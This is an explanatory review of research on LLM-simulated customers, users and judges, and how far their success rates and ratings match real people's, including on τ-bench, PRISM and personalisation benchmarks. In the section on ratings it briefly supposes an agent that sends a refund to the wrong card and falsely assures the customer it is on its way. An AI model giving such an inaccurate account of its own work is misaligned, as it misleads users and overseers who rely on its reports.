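In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6 per cent of its tasks when people played the customer. It completed more when most general-purpose models played the customer, and the highest rate with any of them was 77.8 per cent. A company that relied on the model with the highest rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but get about 36.

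Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, since their conversations did not otherwise look very human.

The team measured resemblance with an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four cover the customer's writing style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the conversations match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

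| Customer | Similarity index | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|
| People, one batch against another | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

The calibration error between batches of people (0.081 in the paper's units) is probably mostly chance. If a group contained 33 tasks and each customer had a 60 per cent chance of success, two batches from the same population would differ by almost 10 points on average. A simulator's error should therefore be compared with about 8 points rather than zero, and GPT-4o comes close to that. The gap between totals cannot exceed the calibration error, so GPT-4o shifted the overall success rate by at most 9.6 points. A simulator can be as bad as the 77.8 per cent figure, but many are better.

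The best simulator also differs between the two columns of the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human success rates as closely as one batch of people matched another, although its index was the fourth lowest of the 31. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index but twice the calibration error of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who wants accurate success rates should therefore not choose a simulator by how human its manner seems.

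Waiting for better models may not help either. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's standing on Chatbot Arena did not reliably predict its index. Gemini 3.1 Pro, several generations newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored only 61.7.

### What simulated customers do differently

Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by comparing how often the model and people show it:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

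where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49.0 per cent of its messages, and people used them in 15.3 per cent, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed only those. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

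Simulated customers also tend to supply details before the agent asks for them, and they seldom push back. When an agent pulled up the wrong booking, a human participant repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and then agreed to have bags added to a trip it had not asked about. Across all conversations, GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

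Such customers probably make the agent's job easier, because it doesn't have to extract information from someone who is vague or annoyed. But the experiment doesn't show that these habits caused the higher success rates. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the habits by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the simulation got worse overall. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

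*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success by replacing hand-written advice with an automatic search. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates instructions for simulated customers. The search selected for versions whose customers resembled the people recorded by Zhou and colleagues on 19 measures of behaviour and covered the range of those people. On shop tasks that the search had not used, one simulator's average across the four behaviour scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. In a blind test, 16 annotators judged the new simulated customers to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, real people 80.0 per cent and the standard simulator 46.5 per cent.

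This is a large improvement in realism, but it doesn't show that an agent will succeed as often with these customers as with people. The example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reason to test the two separately.

### Ratings and the automatic check

After each conversation, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues filled in a survey about the agent. Language models rated the same conversations, and the team examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail. GPT-5.1's overall score for the agent was higher than people's by 18 per cent of the scale, and its score for seeming human was higher by 55 per cent of the scale. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

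People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. Participants judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33 per cent of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The overall association between the two verdicts was weak, at 0.168 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match.

Both the program's scores and the participants' judgements can be wrong. The program accepts only one final state of the database, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. Participants could not inspect the database, so an agent might send a refund to the wrong card, assure the customer that it was on its way, and leave the customer content. When company rules forbade a request and the agent explained this, the customer did not get what they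 wanted, but the program recorded a success in 81 per cent of the conversations that participants put in this category.

The program produced both figures, 63.6 and 77.8 per cent, so they show how its results change when people replace simulated customers. They don't show how many customers the agent satisfied.

### Differences by dialect and country

*Lost in Simulation* first changed only the model that played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could raise an agent's score by almost nine points by choosing a different model to play the customer. The agent may have done better with Sonnet 4.5 partly because that model is newer than the benchmark and could have seen the tasks in training.

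The comparison with people used the smaller set of 18 tasks, which the team chose to cover all levels of difficulty. On those tasks the agent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time with a simulated customer (GPT-4o) and 45.2 per cent with participants in the United States. The second figure combines two groups of similar size whose results were far apart:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error in points |
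|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator estimated the agent's overall success rate almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English, but overestimated it by more than ten points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its agent served one group much worse than the other.

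After the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

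Dialect may not fully explain the difference. The team compared White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect how they deal with a shop's chatbot, and participants may not have typed in their usual dialect during a paid study. The cause matters less for the narrower question of whether one simulator can stand in for everyone, because the simulator did not capture the difference, whatever its cause.

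The team also adjusted the simulated customer. Telling it to use polite words sparingly lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan equivalent raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. These changes in error are hard to interpret because the team also regrouped the tasks by difficulty each time. After the politeness adjustment, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group.

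### Why the two studies disagree about hard tasks

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated customers mostly made the agent look better than it was. *Lost in Simulation* reports errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. These errors largely cancelled out, so the overall success rates differed by 4.8 points even though the calibration error was 15.1.

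Some of this pattern probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. It ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and selected three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five. It then used the same runs as the simulator's results. But five runs measure difficulty poorly. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Because of regression to the mean, tasks selected for extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when rerun, whether the customer is a person or a simulator.

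Its likely size is easy to estimate under a simple assumption. If every long-run success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before testing, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected rate of (k + 1)/7:

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated success rate | Expected rate on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
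| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The average gap between the last two columns is 8.6 points. On this assumption, a simulator that behaved exactly like a person would still show a calibration error of about that size, not far below the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. This error would be smaller if most tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

Regression could therefore explain about half of the unexpected success on the hardest tasks, but it explains almost none of the drop from 60 to 39.0 per cent. It also doesn't explain the difference between dialects, since both groups worked on the same tasks with the same difficulty levels.

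Mistakes by the simulated customer may account for some of the rest. The team examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the simulated customer alone for 40.0 per cent of the failures in simulated conversations. If GPT-4o mishandles the customer's part in a task every time, the task goes into the hardest group even if people find it easy.

Regression to the mean is less likely to have affected Zhou and colleagues' results, because they labelled each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators. They also used a different agent and many more tasks. There is thus fairly strong evidence that simulators can overstate an agent's overall success, but the evidence that they understate its success on hard tasks comes from three tasks and a doubtful measure of difficulty.

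### Limits of role-play

The participants in both studies were acting from on-screen instructions and may have skipped a condition, whereas someone returning their own kettle knows what they want. *Lost in Simulation* blames the human customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures it examined in conversations with people. Real customers would presumably not make some of those mistakes. If so, the success rate measured with people is too low, and the rate measured with simulators is less inflated than it looks.

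Role-play could also have the opposite effect. Participants have written instructions to consult and no money at stake, so real customers may be vaguer and angrier than participants. Records of ordinary use involve no role-play, but they seldom show whether customers got what they wanted.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* points out that people can hardly reproduce τ-bench's detailed scenarios without following a rigid script. In its user study, the interface revealed facts gradually during the conversation and offered suggestions that participants could ignore. This probably made the conversation more natural, but a language model chose the suggestions, so the study still relied partly on a proxy for people.

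Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to filter their human data. GPT-5 scored each conversation for how well the participant had played the role and answered the survey, and the team kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 accepted 36, and a team member agreed with 34 of those. But GPT-5 also rejected 6 of the 40 that the team member would have kept. Removing careless participants is sensible and probably raised the human success rate. The filter may also have removed some people whose behaviour was genuine but odd, whom simulators imitate worst.

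In each study, people also talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators kept roughly the same order of similarity to people. But no people talked to that agent, so the result concerns only the ranking of simulators. Neither study shows whether τ-bench would rank two agents in the same order with human customers.

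### Evidence that rankings survive the swap

The strongest case for simulated users comes from work on other tasks. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with mathematics problems or writing a document. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations and rated the assistants' performance in them.

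With a basic prompt, the simulated user wrote long, polite messages. In the tutoring task, they averaged 90 words, while people's messages averaged 16. The team then gave it profiles of the participants that covered details such as message length, how they asked for clarification and what they wanted from a document. The team compared average ratings after dividing each assistant's conversations by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 averages per task. With profiles, the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a human one cost more than five dollars.

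Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the grading. GPT-4o's ratings of the original human conversations had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with the human ratings. Replacing the person in the conversation therefore reduced agreement only slightly further for tutoring, but more for documents. Human ratings also varied, differing by more than one point in 55.9 per cent of cases where two participants used the same assistant on the same mathematics problem.

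The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 may still be too high, because GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation had to match. If a poor tutor confuses a student, the profile may describe someone who struggles and keeps asking for repetition, and a simulated user with that profile will struggle with the same tutor. The profile would then reflect the assistant as well as the person. To rule this out, the researchers would need to draw the profiles from earlier conversations with other assistants.

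The range of assistants also helped the simulators match people's ratings. In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except the two weak Phi-3 models, which almost any method would put at the bottom. Dou and colleagues then used their simulators to rank 18 assistants, most of which the participants had never tried. For tutoring, GPT-5 came top with a rating of 8.89, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 8.87, but a correlation of 0.77 gives no reason to trust a difference that small.

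*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the human ratings from SimulatorArena as an outside check. It first compares its simulators' ratings with an LLM judge's estimates of what users thought, then repeats the comparison with the human ratings. Specially trained simulators matched the human ratings better than prompted ones at every model size. The simulators rated conversations that people had already held, so this result does not show how well they act as users.

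Kirk and colleagues tested whole rankings more directly. They had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using that person's profile, and rank the same four models. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the models in the same order as people did. When it read the participants' conversations instead, it reversed the top two, which people had separated only narrowly. Its estimates of the models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 and 0.99, although high correlations are easy to reach with four models.

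This agreement masked the simulated users' large bias towards models shown first. The simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2 per cent. For people, the figures were 24.1 and 28.6 per cent. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order in every trial, so the bias affected all four models equally and cancelled out in the averages. With a fixed order, the simulation could easily have picked the wrong winner. The averages also hide how poorly the simulated users predicted individual participants' choices.

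Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models help people manage emotions, ranked models with two simulators from different families. Excluding models that would have scored themselves, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a ranking based on people's comparisons were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. People ranked two models from the middle of both simulated rankings first and second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 dropped several places.

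Simulated users can also misrank systems of similar quality. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulated user's ranking of twelve conversational search systems with a reference ranking from NIST, the American standards agency, which scores the relevance of the results. Kendall's tau was 0.66, with an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.90, so about one pair in six was in the wrong order. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 on data from 2023, with 5 of 15 pairs reversed, and 0.87 on data from 2024. With so few systems, nobody can tell beforehand how closely the simulated ranking will match the reference in a given year.

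For customer service, the user study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* comes closest to testing a ranking with people. The paper compares an agent trained on conversations with standard simulated customers with one trained on a mixture that included the more realistic ones. The second agent did better both against deliberately difficult simulated customers and with people. In 239 conversations with 36 participants on tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent for the first agent. The gap was larger after adjusting for the task. But if the conversations were evenly divided between the agents, two equally good agents would show a raw gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time.

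## Human ratings of inferred profiles and personalised answers

Personalisation has no fixed answer key, because a reply that suits one user can annoy another, whereas on τ-bench the same final database state is correct whoever the customer is. Developers therefore rely even more on proxies when they personalise answers. A model infers the user's profile, and often another model judges whether the answer fits it. Zhang and colleagues compared human judgments with the models' at all three stages: extracting traits, selecting the relevant ones and writing the answer.

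### Traits extracted from real conversations

The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. The team treated all conversations from one internet address as one person's history, although an address can serve a whole household or office. For comparison, the team used three published sets of synthetic conversations. It used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to infer each user's lasting traits from their history. Three paid annotators then rated each of 1,983 traits, from 77 users (47 of them real), as plausible, uncertain or wrong.

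The annotators judged an additional 22 per cent of the traits problematic when they came from real conversations rather than synthetic ones. This is probably because the writer of a synthetic conversation starts with a persona and makes the conversation reveal it, whereas real people ask for things without meaning to describe themselves.

The annotators flagged 1,225 traits, which GPT-5.4 sorted by the probable reason for the objection. In 54 per cent of cases, the model that inferred the traits had overgeneralised, for example by concluding "is learning French" from a single translation request. In another 20 per cent, the excerpt did not support the trait. In 16 per cent, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as when it listed five years of marketing experience for a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter. Because GPT-5.4 judged the reasons,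 these percentages are less certain than the objections themselves.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal with one another (kappa was 0.314). They could judge only whether a conversation supported a trait, not whether the user had it. For example, someone who asks for one French translation may be learning French, even if the conversation doesn't show it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested automatic checkers that look for unsupported traits before they enter a profile. The best checker was RoBERTa, a small, older language model that the team trained on the annotators' labels. It caught 93 per cent of the unsupported traits, and 59 per cent of the traits it flagged were unsupported. With a carefully revised prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 97 per cent, but only 46 per cent of its flags were correct. In a trial on 250 traits, the team sent the traits RoBERTa flagged back to the extracting model for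 revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58 to over 90 per cent. Most extraction errors therefore seem fixable, though some revised traits may be less informative, since a model can make a trait acceptable by making it vague.

### Which traits matter for a request

In the second stage, the annotators and five language models saw 41 requests, each paired with the traits of four real users, and judged whether each trait should affect the answer in any way. The annotators marked about 20 per cent of the traits as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent.

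| Who is compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.426 |
| Two models | 0.597 |
| A model and a person | 0.300 |

The models agree with one another more than people agree among themselves, but they mark two to three times as many traits relevant as people do. A developer who compared the models only with one another would miss this difference and might take their verdicts to be reliable. Agreement between the models shows that they apply a similar standard, but only a comparison with people can show whether people use the same one.

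Much of the gap between models and people may come from how readily each marks a trait as relevant. Suppose a person marks 20 traits out of 100 as relevant, and a model marks the same 20 plus 30 more. They agree on 70 traits and would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A model can therefore mark every trait the person marks and score below the human figure because it marks too many others.

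The way the annotators were selected probably also raised their agreement somewhat. Seven took part in a pilot. The team removed two whose share of "yes" answers was far from the others', and chose the final three from those whose kappas with one another lay between 0.4 and 0.6. If the two removed annotators had marked many more traits relevant than the others did, removing them would also have lowered the share of traits that humans marked relevant, which was 20 per cent.

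Still, the models selected many traits that most annotators did not. Only 37 per cent of the traits Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected were ones most annotators also selected, and this was the best result of the five models. Llama 3.3 found 98 per cent of the traits people wanted, but only 27 per cent of its selections matched theirs.

Training on the human labels helped, but rewording the instructions barely did. Before training, a small Qwen model marked the trait "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After reinforcement learning, it classified the question as factual and the trait as irrelevant. The share of its selections that people endorsed rose from 27 to 61 per cent, but the share of relevant traits it found fell from 94 to 67 per cent.

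The trained model was right 87 per cent of the time, but the published figures imply that people marked only about 18 per cent of the test traits relevant, so a program that never selected any would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. The five untrained models were right 53 to 72 per cent of the time. The same three annotators labelled the training and test data, so training may have taught the model what these particular people consider relevant. A RoBERTa classifier did nearly as well, but it was tested on only five held-out requests.

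### Whether personalised answers are better

In the third stage, each of the five models received the traits that most annotators had marked relevant, instead of selecting its own. The annotators then saw a generic answer and a personalised one in random order. For each trait, they gave a rating from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one). Each annotator gave 367 ratings across 80 pairs of answers.

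They rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6 per cent of cases, including ties. The average rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral point of 3 and so in favour of personalising. Personalising slightly improved the answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 slightly worse. The gains were small even though people had selected the traits for the models. A deployed system has to choose its own, and the second stage suggests that it would use many that people consider irrelevant.

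All five models also acted as judges of the answers:

| Rater | Average rating | Spearman correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 | 3.41 | 0.111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.02 | 0.376 |

Every judge rated personalised answers more highly than people did. Llama 3.3 had the largest bias, at 0.84 points, so it gave the least accurate estimate of how much personalising helps. But its ratings also had the highest correlation with people's, which made it as good as any judge at telling the better cases from the worse ones.

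A correlation of 0.37 looks poor, but the human ceiling is low too. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If a fourth person agreed with each of them equally well, that person's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at roughly

0.325 · √3 / √(1 + 2 · 0.325) ≈ 0.44.

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come fairly close to this. There is therefore stronger evidence that judges overrate personalised answers than that they rank them much worse than another human annotator would.

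One cause of the overrating may be that some judges reward answers for looking personalised. An answer can open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as it would for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that openly mentioned a trait, then compared the ratings of those answers with the rest. People's ratings differed by only 0.03 points. Several of the models with downloadable weights rated answers that openly mentioned a trait higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower.

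The models that named traits most often in their own answers also tended to reward naming most when they judged (Spearman correlation 0.90). Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, named traits in only 5 per cent of its answers and was the only judge to penalise the habit significantly. If the link is real, a model judges personalised answers by the same standard it follows when writing them, and will give higher scores to assistants that follow that standard too.

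But the correlation is based on only five models, so adding one more could change the result. With five items, 0.90 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 match at least this closely, so chance would produce such a result about 4 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent if an equally strong reversed relationship also counted.

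Training reward models on these ratings didn't solve the problem at this stage. The models did no better than the stronger judges, possibly because there were so few ratings to learn from.

### Strangers as judges of what suits a user

The main limit of these results is that no WildChat user saw the profile that Llama 3.3 wrote of them or the answers based on it. The annotators had to imagine what someone with a given trait would like, and an opening that sounds robotic to an annotator may please the user. Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally be the judge.

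Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested how well strangers can predict a person's answers from a description. They took 300 questions from American opinion surveys, each with one respondent's answer. Three crowd workers read a description of the respondent and predicted which of two answers that person had chosen. Their majority verdict was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 62.3 per cent for GPT-4, which was given the same descriptions.

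The result is a reason not to treat any human rating as the user's own, although survey opinions are different from preferences between chatbot answers, and the workers might have done better with whole conversations to read. Zhang and colleagues showed that models' judgments differ from those of human onlookers, but how far either group's judgments are from the users' own remains unknown.

### Predicting users' own choices

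Some datasets record users' own choices, which allows a more direct test. Researchers can give a judge a description of a person, ask which of two answers that person preferred, and score its prediction against the person's actual choice. A judge given such a description is called a persona-prompted judge.

PRISM is the most important source of such choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described their background and values, rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI system. Each then held about six conversations on topics they chose, some about their values or controversial matters. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The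 software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

The ratings therefore come from the people who asked the questions, but those people all spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Sliders also add noise, since the same person may use them differently from one conversation to the next. The models were told to keep answers to 50 words, so PRISM reveals little about who likes long answers.

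The qualities that participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues caution that the topics, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. But if it really is weak, even a profile that accurately records what people say they want will poorly predict what they choose.

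Dong, Hu and Collier tested persona-prompted judges on PRISM and two other sources. They also had the judge state its certainty from 1 to 100, and treated a certainty below 80 as a reason to abstain. These are GPT-4's results:

| Source of the correct answers | Accuracy on all cases | Cases with high certainty | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM participants | 72.8% | 120 of 991 | 90% |
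| Survey respondents | 63.5% | 480 of 3,015 | 80% |
| People reacting to news articles | 59.1% | 4 of 506 | 100% |

GPT-4 reached 94.6 per cent on a fourth dataset, built from Reddit posts, where one of the two answers plainly restated something in the persona. This made the task closer to reading comprehension.

The models are now old, but their results still illustrate a trade-off. Abstaining made GPT-4 much more reliable on PRISM but left it with no verdict on 88 per cent of the choices. The remaining 12 per cent were probably the easiest, including cases where almost anyone would prefer the same answer. A developer who kept only those would discard many of the choices that depend on personal taste. Stated certainty is also useful only if the model is more accurate when it says it is certain. On the survey questions, GPT-3.5 was not, and Command R+ said it was certain about only two of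 3,015.

Dong, Hu and Collier also tested GPT-4 on PRISM after removing everything from the persona except its least important feature. GPT-4 predicted 723 of 995 choices correctly, compared with 720 of 991 with the full persona, which is 72.7 per cent in both cases. The rest of the persona added nothing measurable, so GPT-4 seems to have picked the answer that most people would prefer. The full persona did help on the survey questions, where accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent with the reduced one.

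### Profiles inferred from past choices

A short description may contain too little information, and a user's earlier choices might reveal more. In *SynthesizeMe*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned such choices into a prompt for the judge. A language model first guesses why the user preferred one answer to another, and the program keeps the guesses that lead to correct predictions. The model then writes a persona from these guesses. Finally, the program looks for the past choices that most improve predictions and adds them to the prompt as examples.

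Ryan and colleagues tested this on choices by 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. People supplied all the correct answers, but models decided which cases to keep. GPT-4o-mini selected requests that seemed open to personalisation, and a further filter kept only pairs of answers on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This removes the pairs that any judge would get right, so it lowers LLM judges' accuracy towards 50 per cent, below what they would score on ordinary choices.

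With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Non-personalised reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
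| The same reward model with inferred personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Giving the judge a user's past choices improved its predictions, but giving it a persona inferred from those choices did not. A non-personalised reward model trained on thousands of choices from the same two sources beat every persona-prompted judge. Adding personas to the reward model improved its results by less than one point, well within the margin of error. Knowing what a website's users generally like therefore helped more in predicting a particular user's choices than a profile of that user did. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, which had no such training, but a developer with that data would have to choose between the two approaches.

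Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. It found a match in 56.1 per cent of cases when both came from the same person, and in about 47 per cent when the statement came from a random person. The personas contain some information about the people they describe, but random pairing would have produced most of these matches. The check also relies on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of what counts as a match.

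Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on these results in *P-GenRM* by training a model with 8 billion parameters to infer what a user wants in a particular situation, write scoring criteria and grade answers against them. It predicted 72.7 per cent of the choices on Chatbot Arena and 65.3 per cent on PRISM, compared with 67.2 and 63.3 per cent for a non-personalised reward model of the same size. Combining 16 gradings based on the user's own history with 8 based on the histories of similar users raised the figures to 75.9 and 68.1 per cent.

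This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something personal from real choices. Accuracy fell to 66.9 and 57.7 per cent when the system used only the histories of similar users, so the user's own history mattered. The top figures are probably a little too high, because they are the best of ten reported settings. The system still gets nearly a third of the PRISM choices wrong. It is unclear how much of that error is avoidable, because the benchmark does not record how often users would repeat their own choices.

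### Tests with other sources of correct answers

Choices by the users themselves are scarce, so many tests of personalisation take their correct answers from someone or something else. Dong and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of eight methods, used one dataset with human choices and two with artificial ones:

| Dataset | Who supplied the correct answers | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user sides with the majority |
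|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposed preferences | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by up to 36 per cent. The best method, a shared reward model with a learned code for each user, beat separate reward models for each person by up to 6 per cent. But on the human choices, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which retrieved a user's past choices and did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues attribute that failure to the small language model they used.

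On the human dataset, a system that always followed the majority would already match each annotator at least 81 per cent of the time. If people repeat their own choices about 90 per cent of the time, personalising could add only a few points. The artificial users, by contrast, never contradict themselves, and those in P-SOUPS were designed to disagree with each other. Large gains on such data show that a method can separate users who differ sharply and consistently, but not that real users differ that much. The TL;DR results don't rule out such differences, because five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts have less occasion to show their tastes than people asking for advice.

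The harm from personalising followed the same pattern. Training on one user's preferences lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent with the artificial users, and hardly at all with the human annotators. Both the benefit and the harm may therefore be larger in simulation than in real use.

*PersonaFeedback*, by Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), has people choose the correct answers on behalf of fictional users. The team generated 1,700 personas from 20 real profiles and used 200 of those personas for the benchmark. Models wrote the answers, and nine evaluators picked the one that best suited the persona and was most helpful. Leading models matched the evaluators' choice about 90 per cent of the time on the easy questions and about 70 per cent on the hard ones.

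For the medium and hard questions, the team discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed too little. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes cases where reasonable people differ, which are the cases personalisation is for. Tao and colleagues also used a reward model to estimate how wordy each answer was. In 84 per cent of the easy questions written for a specific persona, the wordier answer was the correct one, so a judge that always picked the wordier answer would have scored nearly as well as the leading models.

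PersonaFeedback separates the ability to use a profile from the ability to infer one, which other tests mix. Models did better with the full persona, but with only fragments of the user's past data they did about as well as with no information. Using a profile is apparently easier than inferring one, which fits the extraction errors that Zhang and colleagues found.

In Personalized RewardBench, a model wrote the correct answers to match a list of the user's wishes and the incorrect answers to miss them. In the main test, Ma and colleagues did not show the reward models the user's profile, so the best score, 72 to 76 per cent, required no knowledge of the user. They explain that personal wishes often overlap with what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice.

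The correct answers were also better in general. Human raters gave them 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness on social and cultural subjects, for example, and gave the incorrect ones 4.30. Gemini-3-Flash was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time when its prompt listed the user's wishes, so the answer key is consistent. But reward models given the user's raw history instead did worse than with neither. When a separate model turned the history into a list of likely wishes, the reward models recovered the loss and often did slightly better.

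### Benchmark accuracy and satisfaction

None of these tests established that users are more satisfied with an assistant when it relies on a more accurate judge or reward model. The tests on PRISM and Chatbot Arena come closest, because the users made the choices. But they used existing answers, and Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to the text it will produce when it steers generation. PersonaFeedback could not measure satisfaction, since its users are fictional.

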